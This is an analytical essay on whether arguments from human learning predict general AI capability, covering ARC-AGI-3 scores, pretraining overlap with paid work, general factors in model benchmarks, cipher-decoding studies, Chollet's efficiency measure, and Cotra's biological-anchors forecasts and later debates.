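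A harness can greatly raise a system's score without making the system more general. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built using knowledge of three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. A better way of remembering earlier moves is less specialised, and human players also remember what happened earlier. If Astra's record-keeping works as well on other long tasks, the higher score fairly describes the complete system. But a score of 99.9% on one set of games isn't enough evidence that it does.

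Practice on similar games could also explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company might have a model invent many similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of these tasks, little in the real test would be unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. When the foundation gave it one of the earlier tests, its reasoning correctly matched numbers to colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never gave the code.

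The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to train for the test, but a company can still generate games in the same general style. The foundation tests models through their public interfaces and can't inspect how they were trained, so we can't tell from Astra's scores alone how much its performance depends on practice with similar games. If it practiced a lot, its 62.7% score reflects near transfer. With very little practice, the same score would be the best evidence so far that an AI system can learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do, at least in small game worlds where each level has a definite winning condition for the player to discover.

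### The overlap between pretraining text and paid work

Language models write contracts, fix software and answer questions about tax, even though developers trained them to predict text. These abilities don't prove Ngo's argument, because the text the models learned to predict includes contracts, software and tax advice. Although nobody planned this text as job training, it records people doing an enormous range of paid work and explaining how they do it.

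Whether accounting is unlike a language model's training depends on how we describe that training. Predicting the next word has little in common with preparing accounts. But when the text is a worked example from an accounting textbook, a model can predict the next figure reliably only by doing the calculation or remembering the answer. Across many such examples, it practises accounting. Playing with blocks gives a child who later becomes an accountant no such practice.

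This overlap also undermines the usual calculation of practice savings. Suppose that a model starting from random parameters would need a million examples to learn to sort invoices, and that a pretrained model needs 100. The practice savings are

(1,000,000 − 100) / 1,000,000 = 99.99%

That would easily meet Ngo's standard if the earlier learning had been about something else. But if pretraining included hundreds of thousands of pages about invoices and bookkeeping, much of the saving comes from earlier practice at nearly the same task, though the formula gives the same number in both cases.

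The experimental evidence fits this explanation. Gemini had been trained on a great deal of text about video games but had hardly any practice controlling one, and it failed at more than nine tasks in ten until it received game training. Unrelated practice improved Cheng and colleagues' models mainly in subjects that are common in pretraining text. *ARC-AGI-3* claims more broadly that current models can automate work only where pretraining covers the field well and a program can check the answers exactly. The foundation wrote this in spring 2026, before the large rise in scores on its own test.

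It also overstates the contrast with people by claiming that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of the subject. The experiments with Wason's card puzzle and with Kolkata's market children showed that people's reasoning also depends on familiar material. People and models probably differ only in degree, and comparing them on tasks that both already know can't measure that difference.

For some purposes, such as drafting a routine contract, it doesn't matter whether a model learned the skill from other contracts or from something unrelated. Forecasters can expect language models to do well in occupations that have left a large written record, and AI companies are training models directly on more tasks by building practice environments for particular jobs. But success in these occupations is weak evidence of how well models will do work that has left little record.

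Pretraining data covers some parts of a chief executive's job much better than others. It includes business-school cases, letters to shareholders, memoirs and transcripts of calls with investors, so a model that drafts a sensible strategy may be drawing on thousands of similar documents. Much less text records what the executive knew at the time of a decision, which options the company rejected, and how colleagues reacted in private. A model's performance on the parts of the job that people write about is therefore weak evidence of whether it could learn the rest.

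## When does a fact about human minds support a claim about machine learning?

An employer who sees that an applicant can draft a sensible company strategy may reasonably expect the applicant to cope with related parts of the job. That inference rests on long experience of other people. It is riskier to infer the same about a language model that drafts an equally good strategy. The fifth step of Ngo's argument extends the inference to machines, which requires a reason to think that people and machines are alike in the relevant way.

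### Shared problems, shared mechanisms and similar behaviour

Two systems may be alike because they face the same problem or because they share a mechanism. Birds and aeroplanes both need lift from the air, so engineers could learn about wings from birds even though aeroplanes don't flap. Mice and people share much of their biochemistry, so a drug that blocks an enzyme in mice will often block it in people. Similar behaviour alone is much weaker evidence that what is true of one system is true of the other. A parrot may greet visitors as a receptionist does, but that doesn't suggest it can also give them directions.

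Different kinds of likeness between human minds and machine learning give different support to the claim that varied training produces general skills. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of memorised routes with a map relies on a shared problem, since varied tasks favour a general method in both brains and artificial networks. But a large model can memorise far more text than a person can, so it may need much more variety before a general method works better than memorising.

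In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a hidden rule relating some numbers, using examples in the input. Models trained on few different rules did well on those rules but badly on new ones, as if they were choosing from a memorised list. Models trained on many thousands of rules solved new ones about as well as a standard statistical method. This is direct evidence that variety in training can produce a general method, although all the rules had the same mathematical form, so the models were generalising only to similar tasks.

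The argument from a shared mechanism is harder to make. Brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, and anything that follows from that alone should be true of both. But people's generality may depend on something else, such as innate drives or years of acting on the world. Until neuroscientists know which features of the brain matter for generality, we can't tell whether current models share them.

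Similarities in behaviour are the easiest to see. People with a varied upbringing and language models with varied training can both discuss many subjects. But a model's training text covers those subjects, so the model could have learned each one separately.

### Does ability at one task predict ability at another?

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and later researchers found it for tests as different as vocabulary, arithmetic and completing visual patterns. They measure it with the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 when there is no such relationship. If we measure scores in standard deviations above the average, the best straight-line prediction is

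predicted score on test B = *r* × score on test A

If the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores is *r* = 0.5, people who are two standard deviations above average in vocabulary will typically be about one above average in arithmetic. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores a single factor could account for. In people, this general factor, known as *g*, usually accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variation. Spearman thought that *g* reflected a real mental resource. Others think that the tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities, or that separate abilities help each other to develop.

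Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that AI abilities need not be correlated in this way, which makes "human-level" a misleading term. A system may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, without ever resembling a person overall. According to *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that when a person does something intellectually sophisticated, we can assume they can do many other such things, but we can't assume the same of a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the view behind terms like "human-level", which places all intelligences on one line and treats humans as the benchmark for general intelligence.

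Studies of language models provide a partial answer. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the models' test scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between their tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general factor accounted for 75% of the variation for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

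Some results do not fit a single factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models and found that three factors explained their scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

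Most of this evidence suggests that a language model's score in one subject is a fairly good guide to its scores in others. But it doesn't show that learning one subject improves another. Suppose a company trains three models on law and chess, and increases the training in both each time:

| Model | Law score | Chess score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 30 |
| Medium | 40 | 50 |
| Large | 60 | 70 |

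The correlation is 1. Yet if the two skills have nothing in common, the company could remove all the legal text and the chess scores would stay the same. Real models also differ in size and training, and Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. Only experiments that change one model's training can show whether one skill improves another. Game training made SIMA 2 worse at science and mathematics.

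Average scores can also hide strange failures. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that AI systems can exceed people on advanced mathematics and still fail some elementary-school problems, whereas in people one skill often predicts similar ones. This is compatible with a general factor, since one model can be better than another on almost every benchmark and still have gaps that no person with its average score would have. The factor describes differences between models, not their resemblance to people, so Garfinkel's objection to the term "human-level" still holds.

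### A cipher test that works differently for people and models

A test has construct validity if it measures the broader ability it is meant to measure. A test that is valid for people can be invalid for a machine, because the machine may succeed or fail for other reasons. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with simple ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode a message, the reader moves every letter back by the same number. If a person correctly decodes even one message with a shift of 13, an examiner can infer that they probably understand the method and so could decode a shift of 2 as well.

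Success at decoding one alphabet-shift cipher is much weaker evidence of a general decoding skill in GPT-4 than in a person. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers and is about 60 times more common in internet text than a shift of 2. When the message was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 version perfectly, but it decoded the version with a shift of 2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

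The content of the message also affected how well GPT-4 decoded it. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the order to produce strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding method is the same for both. It could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test, so not knowing how the words are spelled doesn't explain the errors.

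McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the models' training in next-word prediction. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, the probability of an answer given a coded message is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term is the probability that this answer would produce the message, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that the first term is 20 times higher for the right answer than for a wrong one, but the second term is 100 times higher for the wrong answer. The product of the two terms is then 5 times higher for the wrong answer. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the wrong answer's first term would be zero, and how likely it was as text wouldn't matter.

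McCoy and colleagues reason like evolutionary biologists when they compare the models' errors to human back pain, which comes partly from walking on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the published version, extends the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again finds that the probability of the text and the task affects accuracy. So the comparison with evolution can be useful even when it leads to predictions about how machines differ from people.

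One could object that these models were weak and that simple prompts made them look weaker. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, not that models can't do them. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that asking GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to reason step by step greatly improved their decoding, though it remained far from perfect.

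OpenAI then trained its o1 model specifically to reason, which reduced the influence of pretraining but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* and found that it did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. On harder examples, which used less probable sentences, o1 decoded the common rot-13 cipher better than the rarer shift of 12. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes produced much more reasoning text for the rare version.

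In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three examples of a cipher and asked them to work out the rule and decode a new message. Only an exact match counted. Working out a rule is harder than applying a known one, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. The table shows the percentage of messages that three of the best models decoded correctly. A Polybius cipher replaces each letter with its position in a grid.

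| Model | Rot-13 | Polybius | Text written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2 | 72.9 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 44.3 | 10.7 |
| o1 | 59.9 | 79.4 | 14.9 |

Most people would find the backwards text the easiest of the three, but all three models did worst on it. An examiner who ordered the questions from easiest to hardest for people and stopped at the first failure would seriously underestimate o1.

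In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart reported in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that newer models from OpenAI and Google, and one from DeepSeek, decoded a short rot-13 message. But he tried only one message, with the most common shift. A better test of whether the weakness is gone would use rare shifts and improbable sentences. It should also record whether the model can run code, since a short program decodes every shift equally well.

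### Similar answers from different processes

Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone knows or can do in principle) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that AI researchers should make the same distinction. People and machines can perform alike for different reasons, or perform differently despite having similar competence.

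Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, is the classic example of getting right answers by an unexpected process. He answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression.

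The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell discusses this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave in 2025. She thinks AI researchers run too few experiments like Pfungst's. Her group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about basic ideas such as inside and outside. The solver sees examples of one coloured grid changing into another and has to apply the same change to a new grid. Mitchell's group also asked for the rule in words. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended idea.

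Counting only correct grids would miss this difference. But the rule a model or person states is an imperfect record of how they reached the answer, so the result gives reason to suspect a different process without proving it.

The word "understands" makes such differences easy to miss. When we say a person understands a cipher, we usually mean that they can decode messages, explain the method, apply it to another shift and notice mistakes. In people these abilities tend to go together, so we rarely check each one. A researcher who sees a model decode rot-13 and concludes that it understands shift ciphers is crediting it with three abilities that nobody has tested. Reporting that the model decoded 51% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 13 makes that mistake less likely.

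### Underestimating machines that work differently

Researchers can also be too reluctant to credit a machine with an ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of this error. Auxiliary oversight means overlooking a side issue that stops a model from showing what it can do. Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing a model's method as not genuine because people use a different one.

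The first error is familiar from research on animals and infants. The chimpanzee Viki barely learned to speak, but chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Firestone describes how researchers removed that obstacle by teaching sign language to another chimpanzee, Nim. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes a real difference in ability more likely. Infants, by contrast, did better on a fairer test. They drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

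When Sweigart tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a rot-13 message, a safety filter paused the conversation because coded text can be a sign of misuse. A test that counted the pause as a wrong answer would measure the filter instead of the model's ability to decode.

A dispute about analogies shows why such obstacles can be hard to identify. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogical reasoning. In one kind of question, the task was to work out how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis then invented alphabets that reordered the letters or replaced them with symbols. People did about as well as before, while GPT models did much worse. Webb and his colleagues replied in 2024 that the new questions also required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly.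 When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it scored about as well as people.

The model could find the analogy when it had help with counting, but without help its skill didn't carry over to the new alphabets. For a forecaster, the relevant test is the one that matches workplace conditions. A model used in an office will normally have access to code, so it would be unfair to judge it without that access.

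Mechanistic chauvinism is the mistake of denying that a machine has an ability because it gets the right answers by a different method from people. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It represented the numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometry. People don't do the sum that way, but the network had trained on less than a third of the possible pairs and got nearly all the others right, so its strange method is no reason to deny that it can do this kind of addition.

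The range of cases a method handles is a better guide than its resemblance to human thought. The rotation method works across the whole task, while Clever Hans's method failed as soon as nobody present knew the answer. Ngo's argument depends on machine skills continuing to work when the task changes, whatever process produces them.

### The case for learning from biology

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue that brains and large artificial networks share an important mechanism. They describe evolution as a blind fitting process that produces flight and camouflage without a theory of either, by keeping whatever works over many generations. Training fits a network to its data in a similar way, without anyone giving it the underlying rules. Hasson and his colleagues think that the brain also learns largely by direct fitting, and that psychologists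 have been wrong to expect it to contain simple rules that people can interpret.

The account by Hasson and his colleagues depends on the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A large network trained on many points along a wavy curve can usually interpolate, or fill in the gaps between them. When it extrapolates beyond the last point, its predictions may be useless, because it never learned the formula for the curve. The researchers argue that this limitation matters less than it seems when the data cover the world densely enough, since most new situations then fall between familiar ones.

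If this is right, it supports using facts about brains to predict what networks will do, but it supports far transfer less than one might expect. Varied training would widen the range of familiar situations but give the learner little ability outside that range. On this view, an adult can learn accounting because school and ordinary life have already covered most of what it requires. A developer would then want training data that covered the full range of situations around the target job, and a simulated world very unlike an office might not help. But people sometimes extrapolate by working out an explicit rule, as mathematicians do, and direct fitting doesn't easily explain how.

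Minai's *Bounded Alignment* (2025) is mainly about the limits of human control over AI, but it starts from the claim that animals, especially humans, are the only existing examples of general intelligence and should be the model for it. Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment, on its own behalf, in almost all the situations it meets there, including very new ones. Such an agent needs perception, memory, a model of the world and drives such as curiosity, and it must keep learning throughout its life.

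This list is useful for identifying what current models may lack, but it is weaker as a list of requirements, because a feature that all intelligent animals share may be necessary for intelligence or only for staying alive. Hunger, for example, keeps an animal fed, but it is hard to see why skill at accounting should depend on it. Minai also claims that even a robot waiter would need autonomy, imagination and lifelong learning, and would be worse than useless without them. Companies already get useful work from language models that don't learn during use, although a waiter has to handle more unexpected situations than a program that sorts invoices.

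Minai also defines generality relative to an agent's own environment, so a crow could be generally intelligent without being able to do any human job. This definition leaves open whether a system can do well in an environment it didn't train in, which is what Ngo's argument is about.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers should stop treating skill itself as intelligence. A developer can buy skill at almost any one task with enough data or enough hand-written rules. Chollet defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. For a given level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

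efficiency = average over tasks of: difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the final test is less like the practice. Built-in knowledge and experience count only as far as they are relevant to the task. Suppose three systems learn to run a warehouse equally well and face the same final test, with a difficulty of 0.5 in invented units.

| System | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
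|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 980 | 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 |
| C | 990 | 10 | 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005 |

System C needs the least practice, but its designers had already supplied most of the answer, so it is no more efficient than A. System B is ten times as efficient as either. Practice savings would rank C first, because that formula leaves out whatever came before the practice. Chollet's measure therefore accounts for the fact that pretraining text already covers much paid work. It would count the pages about invoices in a model's training text as built-in knowledge or as experience, and either would lower the score. It would also count whatever evolution gave people, so a fast human learner wouldn't get credit for inherited knowledge.

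These quantities are hard to measure. Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate this length. His ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles should be new to every solver, are a practical substitute. The puzzles require a few basic ideas, which Chollet considers close to innate in people. Mitchell notes that researchers dispute this, though nearly all adults have these ideas.

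Chollet accepts that his tasks are centred on people. He argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the human range is the one we care about and know how to test. Critics of human-centred tests can fairly object that a machine might learn efficiently in some other range, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. That objection matters little for forecasting automation, because the jobs in question are done by people.

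The measure is less useful for predicting which system a company will use. An employer with ten million labelled invoices has no reason to prefer a system that learns efficiently over a less efficient one that makes fewer mistakes. Efficient learning becomes valuable in jobs that offer little practice, such as a chief executive's.

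## How has the analogy been used in AI forecasts, and how have they fared?

The best-known attempt to use human development to estimate when advanced AI will arrive is the 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Ngo largely deferred to it on timing. The report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation developers would need to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. Holden Karnofsky, then her colleague, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found the report the most informative forecast on the subject.

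### Evolution and a lifetime as amounts of computation

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, but she had to decide what counted as the brain's training. She used several answers, which she called biological anchors.

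The lifetime anchor counts only what one brain does while growing up. Cotra told Filan that her central estimate was about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, since the brain has roughly that many synapses and each fires about once a second. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which gives

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Cotra adjusted this figure upward because engineers' early designs are usually less efficient than nature's, as cameras are compared with eyes, and because AI models had always needed more practice than people to learn a task. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have succeeded already. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated summary of the report, gives her adjusted median as about 10<sup>28</sup>. Her caution was justified, since Google's language model PaLM used about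 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2022, more than the unadjusted figure for a lifetime, and did not transform the economy.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, over about 1.2 billion years, or 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> of these animals were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons. Her median was about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, which works out at some 2,500 a second for each animal:

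10<sup>21</sup> × 2,500 × 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup>

The two medians therefore differ by a factor of 10<sup>13</sup>. Both estimate what it took to "train" a human, and they differ entirely because they count different parts of human history as the training. Byrnes's preferred mapping, in which a training run is like one person's life, points to the lower figure, and the mapping he rejects to the higher.

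Cotra based most of her forecast on anchors between these extremes. Three of them assume an artificial network somewhat larger than the brain and use the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much data it would need. The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight in the forecast |
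|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Network trained on short tasks | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Network trained on medium tasks | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Network trained on long tasks | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. She then estimated how fast algorithms would improve, computing prices would fall and companies' spending would grow. She concluded that transformative AI had a chance of about 8% of arriving before 2030 and 47% of arriving before 2050.

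Some readers treated the evolution anchor as a safe upper limit because repeating all of evolution's work would surely be enough. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the animals also needed a world to live in, and simulating one would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. Ege Erdil, a forecaster at Epoch AI, noted that the anchor also did not correct for the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe, though he later decided that the correction made little difference. The total may instead be too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* used the energy available to animals to calculate an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, a fifth of Cotra's median.

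### Why short tasks lower the estimate

The three network anchors differ in what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act before its developers can tell whether it did well. A language model predicts the next word and is immediately right or wrong. A StarCraft player finds out after ten minutes. For natural selection, one example takes an animal's whole life. The length of an example multiplies the cost of training:

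computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra's horizons ranged from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and she named them as the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. If a system could learn to run a company only by running companies for years at a time, training would be extremely expensive. But if most of what it needs carries over from short tasks, developers can do most of the training cheaply on those and finish with a few long examples.

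Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, put numbers on this idea in a written debate that Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published as *AI Timelines* in 2023. He imagined a model that trains on 100 trillion predictions of what comes next, and suggested that it might then need only 100 million examples, or fewer, of tasks that last a million seconds (about 12 days). If each short example lasts about a second, the total experience is

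10<sup>14</sup> × 1 + 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds

If all 100 trillion examples had lasted a million seconds, the total would have been 10<sup>20</sup> seconds, which is 500,000 times as much. The saving depends on very strong transfer from short tasks to long ones. In the terms used for human learning, the practice savings on the long tasks would have to be

(10<sup>14</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) / 10<sup>14</sup> = 99.9999%

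Kokotajlo guessed these numbers. Even if he was right, the long examples would add up to about three million years of experience. A developer can produce that much in software by running many copies of a model at once, but can't collect that much from real strategic decisions. Kokotajlo's mixture would greatly reduce the amount of computation needed, which worried Cotra, but would leave much of the data shortage that worried Ngo.

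### Cotra's update and the later record

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her estimate of the chance of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because she no longer thought it required the human ability to learn very new things efficiently. She had expected long training tasks mainly because she thought a model would need them to acquire that ability. She had seen little sign that models were acquiring it with little compute, but she now thought developers could train a model directly on programming and AI research, where data is plentiful, and that the faster research that followed would produce more flexible systems later.

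By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) blames the error mainly on one number. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figures put the improvement at about 200%. She had relied mostly on a single study of image recognition, and had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, the difference is large:

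3.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 600

10.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 140,000

When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the forecast moved to 2030.

The anchors had little to do with the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date, because the highest and lowest cancel out. The forecast's failure is therefore poor evidence against comparing AI with human development. The corrected date of 2030 is also poor evidence for the comparison, since it matches what forecasters currently expect, not something that has happened. Kokotajlo has said that years ago he changed the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the answer probably comes from the forecaster's intuition.

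Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-task anchor refuted, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and they still aren't AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a *training* example, with the length of task that a finished model can complete about half the time, which the article takes from the research organisation METR. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can do programming tasks that take people several hours, that is some evidence that training on short examples transfers to longer tasks. The evidence is limited because developers also train their models on longer programming tasks.

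### The savannah and the boardroom

In the 2023 debate, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Their median estimates were 13, 4 and 40 years away, respectively. They disagreed partly about transfer, the ability to apply what was learned in one setting to a very different one. Cotra described people as having "savannah-to-boardroom generalization", since the genes that built brains for hunting antelope also build brains that can run companies. She thought language models had nothing like it. In her view, a model that translated into French after seeing two examples already knew both languages and had only worked out which task it was doing.

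For Erdil this was a major reason to expect slow progress. He thought AI systems would become very good at some things and keep strange weaknesses in others, citing reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe. Cotra leaned towards thinking that human-like transfer would not arrive within the next decade, but she expected AI to transform research without it. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which inherits an instinct for catching salmon. In her view, a model trained intensively on code could replace an engineer and still be slow to learn to hunt antelope, whereas a Stone Age baby brought to the present could learn to program. Kokotajlo also expected such specialists but thought their gaps would cause much less delay.

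Cotra proposed a test in which developers would train a system to learn unfamiliar video games, using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and then give it a first-person shooter. If the system became decent at the shooter after about an hour of play, Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view, and she would have moved towards Kokotajlo's. DeepMind's experiments with game-playing agents come closest to this test, but the new games mostly required skills that the agents had already practised.

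When the three revisited the debate in 2025, the speed of progress had changed their views. Cotra had expected a benchmark of tasks lasting up to a few hours to challenge AI systems for two or three years, but the systems were improving about twice as fast as she had predicted, so her timelines became much shorter. Kokotajlo kept his median for AGI at 2027. Erdil shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, because AI revenue and mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected, although the ability to stay coherent over long tasks had not.

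Erdil guessed in 2023 that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that a single AI company might have revenue of about $30 billion a year in ten. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. But Cotra was too optimistic in expecting an assistant that could book flights and shop reliably before AI could do an hour of programming. The programming came first. That order would be expected if skill depends more on direct training than on transfer, because programming has plentiful examples and its results can be checked automatically.

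### Do developers have to copy evolution's route?

Cotra's grizzly bear example is a version of an older objection to Ngo's argument. Natural selection produced accountants and chief executives only indirectly, because it didn't select for those skills, whereas a developer who wants an AI accountant can train it directly on accounting work.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano notes that evolution did not select people for usefulness, whereas developers do select models for it. He would therefore train a broadly trained model further on real tasks rather than hope that its existing skills were enough. On this view, training can achieve more than human history suggests, since people became good at modern jobs without having been selected for them. Cotra cited an unpublished document of his titled "Doing without transfer".

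Ngo can accept part of this, because he allows weeks or months of further training. A model that learned to plan in simulations and then practised on a company's real work would still fit his argument. But he doubts that real work can provide *most* of the training for a job like a chief executive's. The dispute is therefore about how much of the training can come from real work, and the answer probably differs between jobs. Direct training looks more promising for an accountant, whose work leaves millions of similar records, than for a chief executive.

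Adam Gleave, also an AI safety researcher, suggested another way to avoid the problem. Narrow AI systems might become so good at building AI that they could quickly train a new system for each task. Together, these systems could cover any job on demand, so none would need to be general. This would save engineers a lot of time. But each new system would still need examples or a simulation to learn from, so Ngo's point about scarce data applies here too, unless the systems that do the training can also find ways to learn from much less data.

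### Learning inside real organisations

Direct training may also be slow for practical reasons. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI develops, because systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing tasks in real organisations. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra asked what would happen if models learned how to learn by training on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would be strong evidence against his view.

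Cotra thought AI companies were attempting exactly this. She imagined that 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the real examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. The practice savings would be

(10,000,000 − 10,000) / 10,000,000 = 99.9%

An AI company could plausibly pay for 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work, but it would have much more trouble finding as many comparable examples of someone running a large company for several years.

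Narayanan adds that the consequences of mistakes matter as well as the amount of data. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, while a shopping agent that orders the wrong goods costs money. Such losses make it harder to let a system learn by trial and error on real tasks. He says the most convincing evidence against his view would be for developers to produce a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory. His examples are driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

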